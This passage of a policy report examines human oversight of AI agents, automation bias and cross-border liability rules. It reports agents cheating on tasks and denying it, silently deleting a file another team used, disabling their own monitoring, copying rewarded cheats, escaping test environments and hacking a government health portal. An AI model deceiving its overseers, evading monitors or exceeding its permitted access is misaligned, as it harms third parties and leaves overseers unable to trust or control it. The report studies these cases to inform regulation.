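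People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). This supports the Japanese ministries' advice that approvers should think through the grounds for a decision independently, but an approval prompt normally shows the agent's proposal first.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and contained a silent error, which the checks missed, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

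Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This gives some support to IMDA's suggestion that companies measure how quickly people respond to an agent's proposals.

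Programming skill helped participants fix silent errors, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are too small to estimate the size of this effect reliably.

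Participants readily noticed errors that made the checks fail. If an employee had been approving rebookings the night of Mei's cancelled flight, a screen flagging her new fare as nine times the old one would probably have helped more than a reminder to be careful.

The AI company Anthropic ran a larger test with its coding agent, Claude Code, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and approved or rejected the agent's actions. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had run.

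Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake than a developer would at work.

That difference may matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When any of the nine tested experts on their real tasks, the evidence of bias was much weaker. A loan officer who reviews 15 applications a day may therefore do far better than Anthropic's testers, but it would be unwise to assume the same of an employee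 who approves hundreds of routine actions.

### How people use approvals at work

Data from real use also suggests that many people stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They seem to pay more attention to occasional decisions about the whole task than to frequent small ones.

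Many users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had saved a rule that let the agent run practically any command. Tencent's coding agent also offers permanent approvals, so its users could do the same.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent.

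This is plausible, though not every interruption is oversight. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help.

The study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. A regulator would presumably want more human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic's model classified the actions and sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement, so the true figures may be lower.

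Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits when its agents run for longer, but its data supports the advice for software development. The case is weaker in other fields, because developers can test code before they release it, whereas checking legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

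### Agents that cheat or conceal

A reviewer also depends on the agent to report its work honestly. The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. At the bottom of the ranking, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

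In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the amount of free space would have approved the result.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. That gap matters for the law because high-risk categories usually depend on what an agent is for, so a loan agent would fall into the same category whether it ran on the most honest model or the least.

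Asking an agent what it did may not reveal whether it broke the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat. It counted as cheating any step that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used another AI model to find the cheating and warns that it may have missed some.

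Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. The catalogue can't show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened the systems it uses to monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

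When several agents work together, rejecting one agent's bad action may not stop others from repeating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A reviewer in such a system therefore needs to keep rejected work away from the other agents as well as refuse it. IMDA's advice to limit the memory that agents share would help.

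More agents also mean more work for the reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can check them. A system can reach this point long before anything visibly fails.

### An illustration with 500 actions a day

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. If every approval request uses some of it, a company can make its agent less safe by having it request more approvals.

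Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. Twenty of the 500 are irreversible, including three of the harmful ones. One reviewer approves or rejects all 500 actions, spending about ten seconds on each. Another reviews only the 20 irreversible actions and spends four minutes on each. The hurried reviewer catches 10% of the harmful actions she sees, and the careful one catches 60%. These rates are assumptions, but the first is close to the result for Anthropic's testers and the second to the result for the advanced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

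| | Reviews all 500 actions | Reviews the 20 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 83 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Harmful actions seen | 5 | 3 |
| Assumed detection rate | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Irreversible harmful actions missed | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Reversible harmful actions missed | 1.8 | 2 |

The careful reviewer catches more than three times as many harmful actions as her colleague in about the same time. She would still catch more even if her detection rate were only 20%. She misses both reversible harmful actions because she never sees them, but the company can undo them if someone finds them in time.

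Her advantage depends on software correctly identifying irreversible actions. If it mislabelled all three harmful actions, she would see none of them, and the hurried reviewer would do slightly better.

Even the careful reviewer misses more than one irreversible harmful action a day, which is far too many if each is a payment to the wrong person. Adding an automatic check would help, but a person and a check may miss the same things. Anthropic's check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

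### Replies to the problem

Regulators and companies have four main ways to rely less on constant human attention, and several frameworks already use them.

| Reply | Where it is already in use |
|---|---|
| Fewer, better-placed checkpoints | Singapore's framework for agents; SAFR, the safeguards published by Singapore's central bank; the French regulator's proposal for critical actions |
| Automatic limits | Singapore's framework and SAFR; China's policy on agents, which calls for built-in guardrails; Japan's business guidelines, which recommend limited permissions |
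| Reversible actions | Singapore's framework and SAFR, as a factor in assessing risk; China's policy, which calls for tools to reverse improper behaviour; the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can reverse a high-risk system's output |
| Liability for the whole process | Japan's civil liability guidance, if the company was careless; Vietnam's AI law, for high-risk systems, even if it was not |

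Anthropic's figures on rejected plans support having fewer, more important checkpoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ways to do this, such as reviewing plans before the agent carries them out, and having agents flag irreversible actions and their own uncertainty. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person who needs to change the details of an action, instead of just asking for a yes or no.

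But a plan can look sensible and still go wrong. Mei's agent planned to find alternative flights, pick one, pay and confirm, and most reviewers would have approved that. The S$4,100 fare appeared only after the agent had searched, so a checkpoint before payment would still have been necessary. Attackers can also exploit checkpoints. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

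An automatic limit, such as a spending cap of S$600, works as well on the five-hundredth booking as on the first. Checks that have to judge an action's purpose are less certain, and Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Any limit also has to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to notice mistakes. This may be easy for much of what agents do now, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. A travel company could have its agent reserve a seat and delay payment until the customer confirms. But some fares don't allow this, and people can only reverse a mistake if they notice it. To recover the file the agent deleted in Gray Swan's test, the team would have needed a backup and a reason to look for the file.

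A company that must pay for harm caused by a badly designed overall process, or for any harm from a high-risk agent, has a reason to test whether human checkpoints or automatic limits prevent more harm, and to use the better one.

A company can make that comparison by copying Anthropic's experiment. It can occasionally show reviewers fake harmful requests, block the actions whatever the reviewers decide, and count how many requests they reject. This would show more than the overall rejection rate that IMDA suggests tracking, and regulators could ask for the results. For example, if a bank relies on a loan officer's approval to keep its agent out of Vietnam's high-risk category, regulators could ask it to show how many planted bad decisions the officer catches.

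## Which rules apply when an agent works across borders?

Suppose Mei's booking company, which is based in Singapore and runs its agent on a model from a US developer, starts selling flights to people in Japan, South Korea, China and the EU. In each market, the agent makes the same mistake it made with Mei and buys a S$4,100 seat without asking.

The company has to meet each market's rules before it launches. Its customers have to find a court that will hear them and learn which country's law the court will apply. They then have to collect money from a company that may own nothing in their country.

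### Japan

Japan requires little before launch, and the company doesn't have to register its agent. Japan's data protection law covers foreign companies that sell to people in Japan, so the company generally needs a customer's consent before passing her details to the US developer, unless the developer meets Japanese standards for protecting them. A foreign company that continuously does business in Japan must also register itself and name a representative there.

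METI's guide to civil liability ends with a few pages on international disputes. They mainly cover claims outside a contract and draw on the ministry's February 2025 e-commerce guidelines.

If a customer in Osaka agreed to arbitration, a Japanese court will dismiss her lawsuit when the company asks it to, although Japanese law lets consumers cancel such agreements. Otherwise, a court can hear a claim against a company with no Japanese office if the claim concerns the company's business in Japan. METI considers it important whether the company offers its service in Japanese. A court can also hear the case if the harm occurred in Japan, unless nobody could normally have foreseen harm there. A company with a Japanese-language app would struggle to argue that. The US developer might have a slightly better chance, because it dealt only with the Singapore company.

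The court would then decide which law applies. The company's terms probably specify Singapore law, and Japanese courts normally respect such a choice, but a consumer who lives in Japan can still rely on Japan's mandatory consumer rules. For a claim outside the contract, such as one against the developer, a court usually applies the law of the place where the harm occurred. METI's distinction between assistive and substitutive AI becomes relevant if that place is Japan. Even if the harm occurred elsewhere, the customer can't recover more than Japanese law would allow.

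METI does not explain where a purely financial loss occurs when, for example, the customer's bank is in Osaka, the agent ran on a server in another country, and the money went to an airline in a third.

Someone who wins a judgment abroad may still struggle to collect in Japan. According to METI, they must file a separate action there, the judgment must be final, and neither its content nor the procedure behind it may violate Japanese public policy. In 1997, Japan's Supreme Court refused on public policy grounds to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment.

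The customer in Osaka has the opposite problem, because she would have a Japanese judgment against a company whose money is in Singapore. Singapore courts generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. If the company has no office in Japan and ignores the lawsuit, she might win the case but be unable to collect the money.

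She might do better to sue in Singapore, where the Small Claims Tribunals hear service disputes worth up to S$20,000 without lawyers. METI expects claimants to compare countries' laws, procedures and enforcement before choosing where to sue. That makes sense for a business with a large claim, but a traveller who has lost S$4,100 will probably ask her card issuer to reverse the payment instead.

### South Korea

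South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in South Korea. Booking travel is not a high-impact use, so a foreign company whose agent books trips for users there mainly has to tell them about the AI and label its output. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, recommends giving the notice in Korean. According to the guide, the rules are flexible about output that stays inside a service but stricter about output that people can download or share. An emailed itinerary leaves the app, so it may need a clearer label than a chat message.

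A foreign company without a Korean office must also name a local representative if it meets any of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the year

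A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

It is unclear how to measure AI revenue for a company that sells tickets through an agent. At Mei's original fare, the company would reach 10 billion won with roughly 19,000 tickets if the full price counts, or about 380,000 if only a 5% commission counts.

The representative deals with the science ministry and does not compensate customers. The thresholds save small companies money, but they also mean the ministry may have nobody in the country to contact when a small foreign company fails to notify its users.

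A customer in Seoul can generally sue at home if the foreign company directed its business at South Korea, and she keeps the protection of mandatory Korean consumer rules. If she won, she would have as much trouble collecting in Singapore as the customer in Osaka.

### China

The company probably can't launch the same agent in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025. Under Chinese rules, the agent would probably also need filings that, in practice, only a company with a presence in China can make. The authorities can have network operators block a foreign service that breaks the rules on generative AI.

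The company would therefore need a Chinese subsidiary or partner, and probably a Chinese model. It would in effect be running a different agent with a different developer, so its tests in Singapore would reveal little about how the new model handles a cancelled flight.

China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to foreign companies that serve people in China and requires them to have an office or a representative there. A company that sends personal data out of China may have to pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate.

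Since March 2024, the rules have exempted data that a company must send abroad to carry out a contract with the customer, such as a flight booking, which the rules list as an example. The exemption could cover sending a passenger's name and passport number to a Japanese airline. It probably wouldn't cover sending the agent's memory of her earlier trips to a model in another country, because issuing a ticket doesn't require it.

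For data outside the exemption, a company generally needs a standard contract or certificate once it has exported ordinary personal data on 100,000 people since the start of the year. It needs a security assessment once that total exceeds one million. The thresholds are much lower for sensitive data.

These barriers help a customer in Shanghai who wants her money back, because she can sue the subsidiary at home, and it is likely to have money in China. Recovering the money from the parent company might be harder. The top courts of Singapore and China signed a memorandum in 2018 on enforcing each other's money judgments, but it is not binding and covers commercial cases, so it may not help a consumer.

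### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and to foreign deployers if their system's output is used there. For flight bookings, the company mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. The GDPR will usually also require it to name an EU representative. The US developer has more to do, because a foreign developer of a general-purpose model normally needs its own EU representative and must give technical information to companies that build on the model.

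A customer in Berlin can usually sue a foreign company in Germany if the company directed its business there, for example through a German-language site with prices in euros. But this rule excludes transport contracts unless they combine travel and accommodation for a single price, so she cannot use it against the airline. She has a better argument against the booking company, which sold her a booking service, though the company may reply that the whole purchase was one transport contract.

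Under the EU's new product liability rules, someone injured by a foreign manufacturer's agent can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, so they don't have to collect compensation abroad. The rules don't cover an unwanted fare.

| Market | Main steps before launch | Can the customer sue at home? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Consent or safeguards for sending data abroad; a registered representative if the company does business there continuously | Probably | Collecting in Singapore |
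| South Korea | AI notice and labels; a local representative if the company is large enough | Probably | Collecting in Singapore |
| China | A local presence, filings, checks on data exports and probably a Chinese model | Yes, against the subsidiary | Entering the market |
| EU | AI notice; a data protection representative | Probably, against the booking company | Collecting in Singapore |

The booking company may owe refunds under several countries' laws, while its claim against the US developer depends on one contract. American developers' standard terms often specify American law and cap what the developer must pay. Unless the booking company can negotiate better terms, it will bear most of the loss from a mistake that began with the developer's model.

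### The Medicare breach

Mei's counterparts abroad at least know which company they dealt with, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website that had no dealings with OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It appeared in Information Age, a magazine published by Australia's professional body for technology workers.

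The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a health research agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

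| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
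| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay, though the government also lost time. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the incident before it told anyone in Australia, and then used an inbox meant for the public. If Australia had had Vietnam's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report by about mid-August. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, because that would have required better monitoring.

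OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

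Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually depend on intent, and OpenAI had only told its agent to research spending. A government review has suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Much like METI's approach to substitutive AI, this offence would depend on how the company set up and ran the system rather than on intent.

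Australia's government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but they do not yet require anyone to report misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents involving agents. The review recommends only that officials consider deadlines for such reports, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). New laws from 2027 may make reporting mandatory (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

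Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Albanese has also called for global safeguards. Australia needs other countries' help because, although OpenAI has customers in Australia and therefore a reason to obey Australian law, a developer with no business there could ignore a fine.

### Europe's inquiries into escaped agents

The EU already has a regulator with power over the largest AI developers, but it isn't clear whether its rules cover testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three organisations' systems.

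Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics include whether models run in environments they cannot escape, who outside the companies evaluates them, and how the companies monitor their use.

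The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

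The Commission has a reasonable argument. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks from developing the models as well as from selling or using them. An agent under test may also lack the safeguards of the public version, as the one that hacked the Medicare portal did. But the Act refers to risks "at Union level", which may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any EU organisations.

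### What could narrow the gaps

On 24 September, Singapore's Tan Kiat How argued that countries can cooperate without adopting the same rules. He wants governments to agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards, and how to report incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Such agreement is more realistic than a common liability law, because governments disagree so much about who should pay.

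Technical standards could save companies the most repeated work. If the booking company gets certified under ISO/IEC 42001, it can show the certificate to business partners everywhere. But the certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The EU is writing its own standards for high-risk AI, and companies that meet them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

Mappings between frameworks help in a similar way, because a company can use them to avoid documenting the same control twice. In October 2023, Singapore's IMDA and the US standards institute NIST published one that matches the checks in AI Verify to NIST's risk management framework. There is also a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001. But a mapping adds nothing to the frameworks it connects, so it doesn't make AI Verify's original tests any more useful for agents.

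The booking company could use the Hiroshima reporting framework, the G7's questionnaire for developers, to learn about the US developer's general practices, but probably not how the model behaves when a flight is cancelled. The framework is unlikely to help with the company's Chinese model because China is not in the G7.

Singapore could promote common tests for agents when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. ASEAN works by consensus, so Singapore can't make Vietnam soften its liability rule or make other members adopt it. A shared test is a more modest goal. It could help a Vietnamese bank and a Singaporean travel company equally, because both need to know how often an agent makes a wrong payment.

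The United States announced in September that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But governments can only pass on what they know, and in the Medicare case OpenAI told nobody in Australia for almost three months. The channel therefore also needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents to their governments.

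In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The organization might help developing countries that have little say in the G7 or in standards bodies. It would have much less effect on agents like the booking company's if the United States did not join, because American companies build many of the models those agents use.

### Should the rules be the same everywhere?

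Complying with different rules is expensive mainly because each country adds fixed costs. The booking company pays roughly the same for legal advice whether it has a thousand customers in a country or a million. A large competitor can easily afford this, but a small company may stay out of smaller markets, leaving customers there with less choice. South Korea reduces this problem by requiring a local representative only from companies above certain thresholds. Conflicting rules can also make an agent less safe if a company has to maintain several versions and forgets to fix a fault in one of them.

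The company can meet many countries' expectations with a single design if it follows the most protective of them. For example, its agent could show the price and wait for the customer's approval before paying. This would follow Singapore's guidance and fit China's policy of giving users the final say. It would also make it much easier to satisfy the EU's rule that customers expressly accept an obligation to pay, and would be good evidence of due care in Japan. The company would still need to make filings in China and have a representative in Europe.

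The best argument for letting countries keep different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. In a few years, officials could check whether banks' agents make fewer serious mistakes under Vietnam's strict liability than under Japan's fault-based rule, or whether Vietnamese banks avoid useful agents. If every country had copied the EU's AI Act in 2024, they might all now be waiting for the same delayed standards.

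But governments can learn from differing liability rules only if they can compare the results, and customers bear the losses in the meantime. If Vietnam counts an overpayment as a serious incident and Japan doesn't record it, they will learn very little by comparing records. It therefore makes sense to let liability rules differ for now but agree soon on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain. Governments would lose little by giving up their own reporting forms, and a company whose agent fails in five countries could send all five the same report on the same day.
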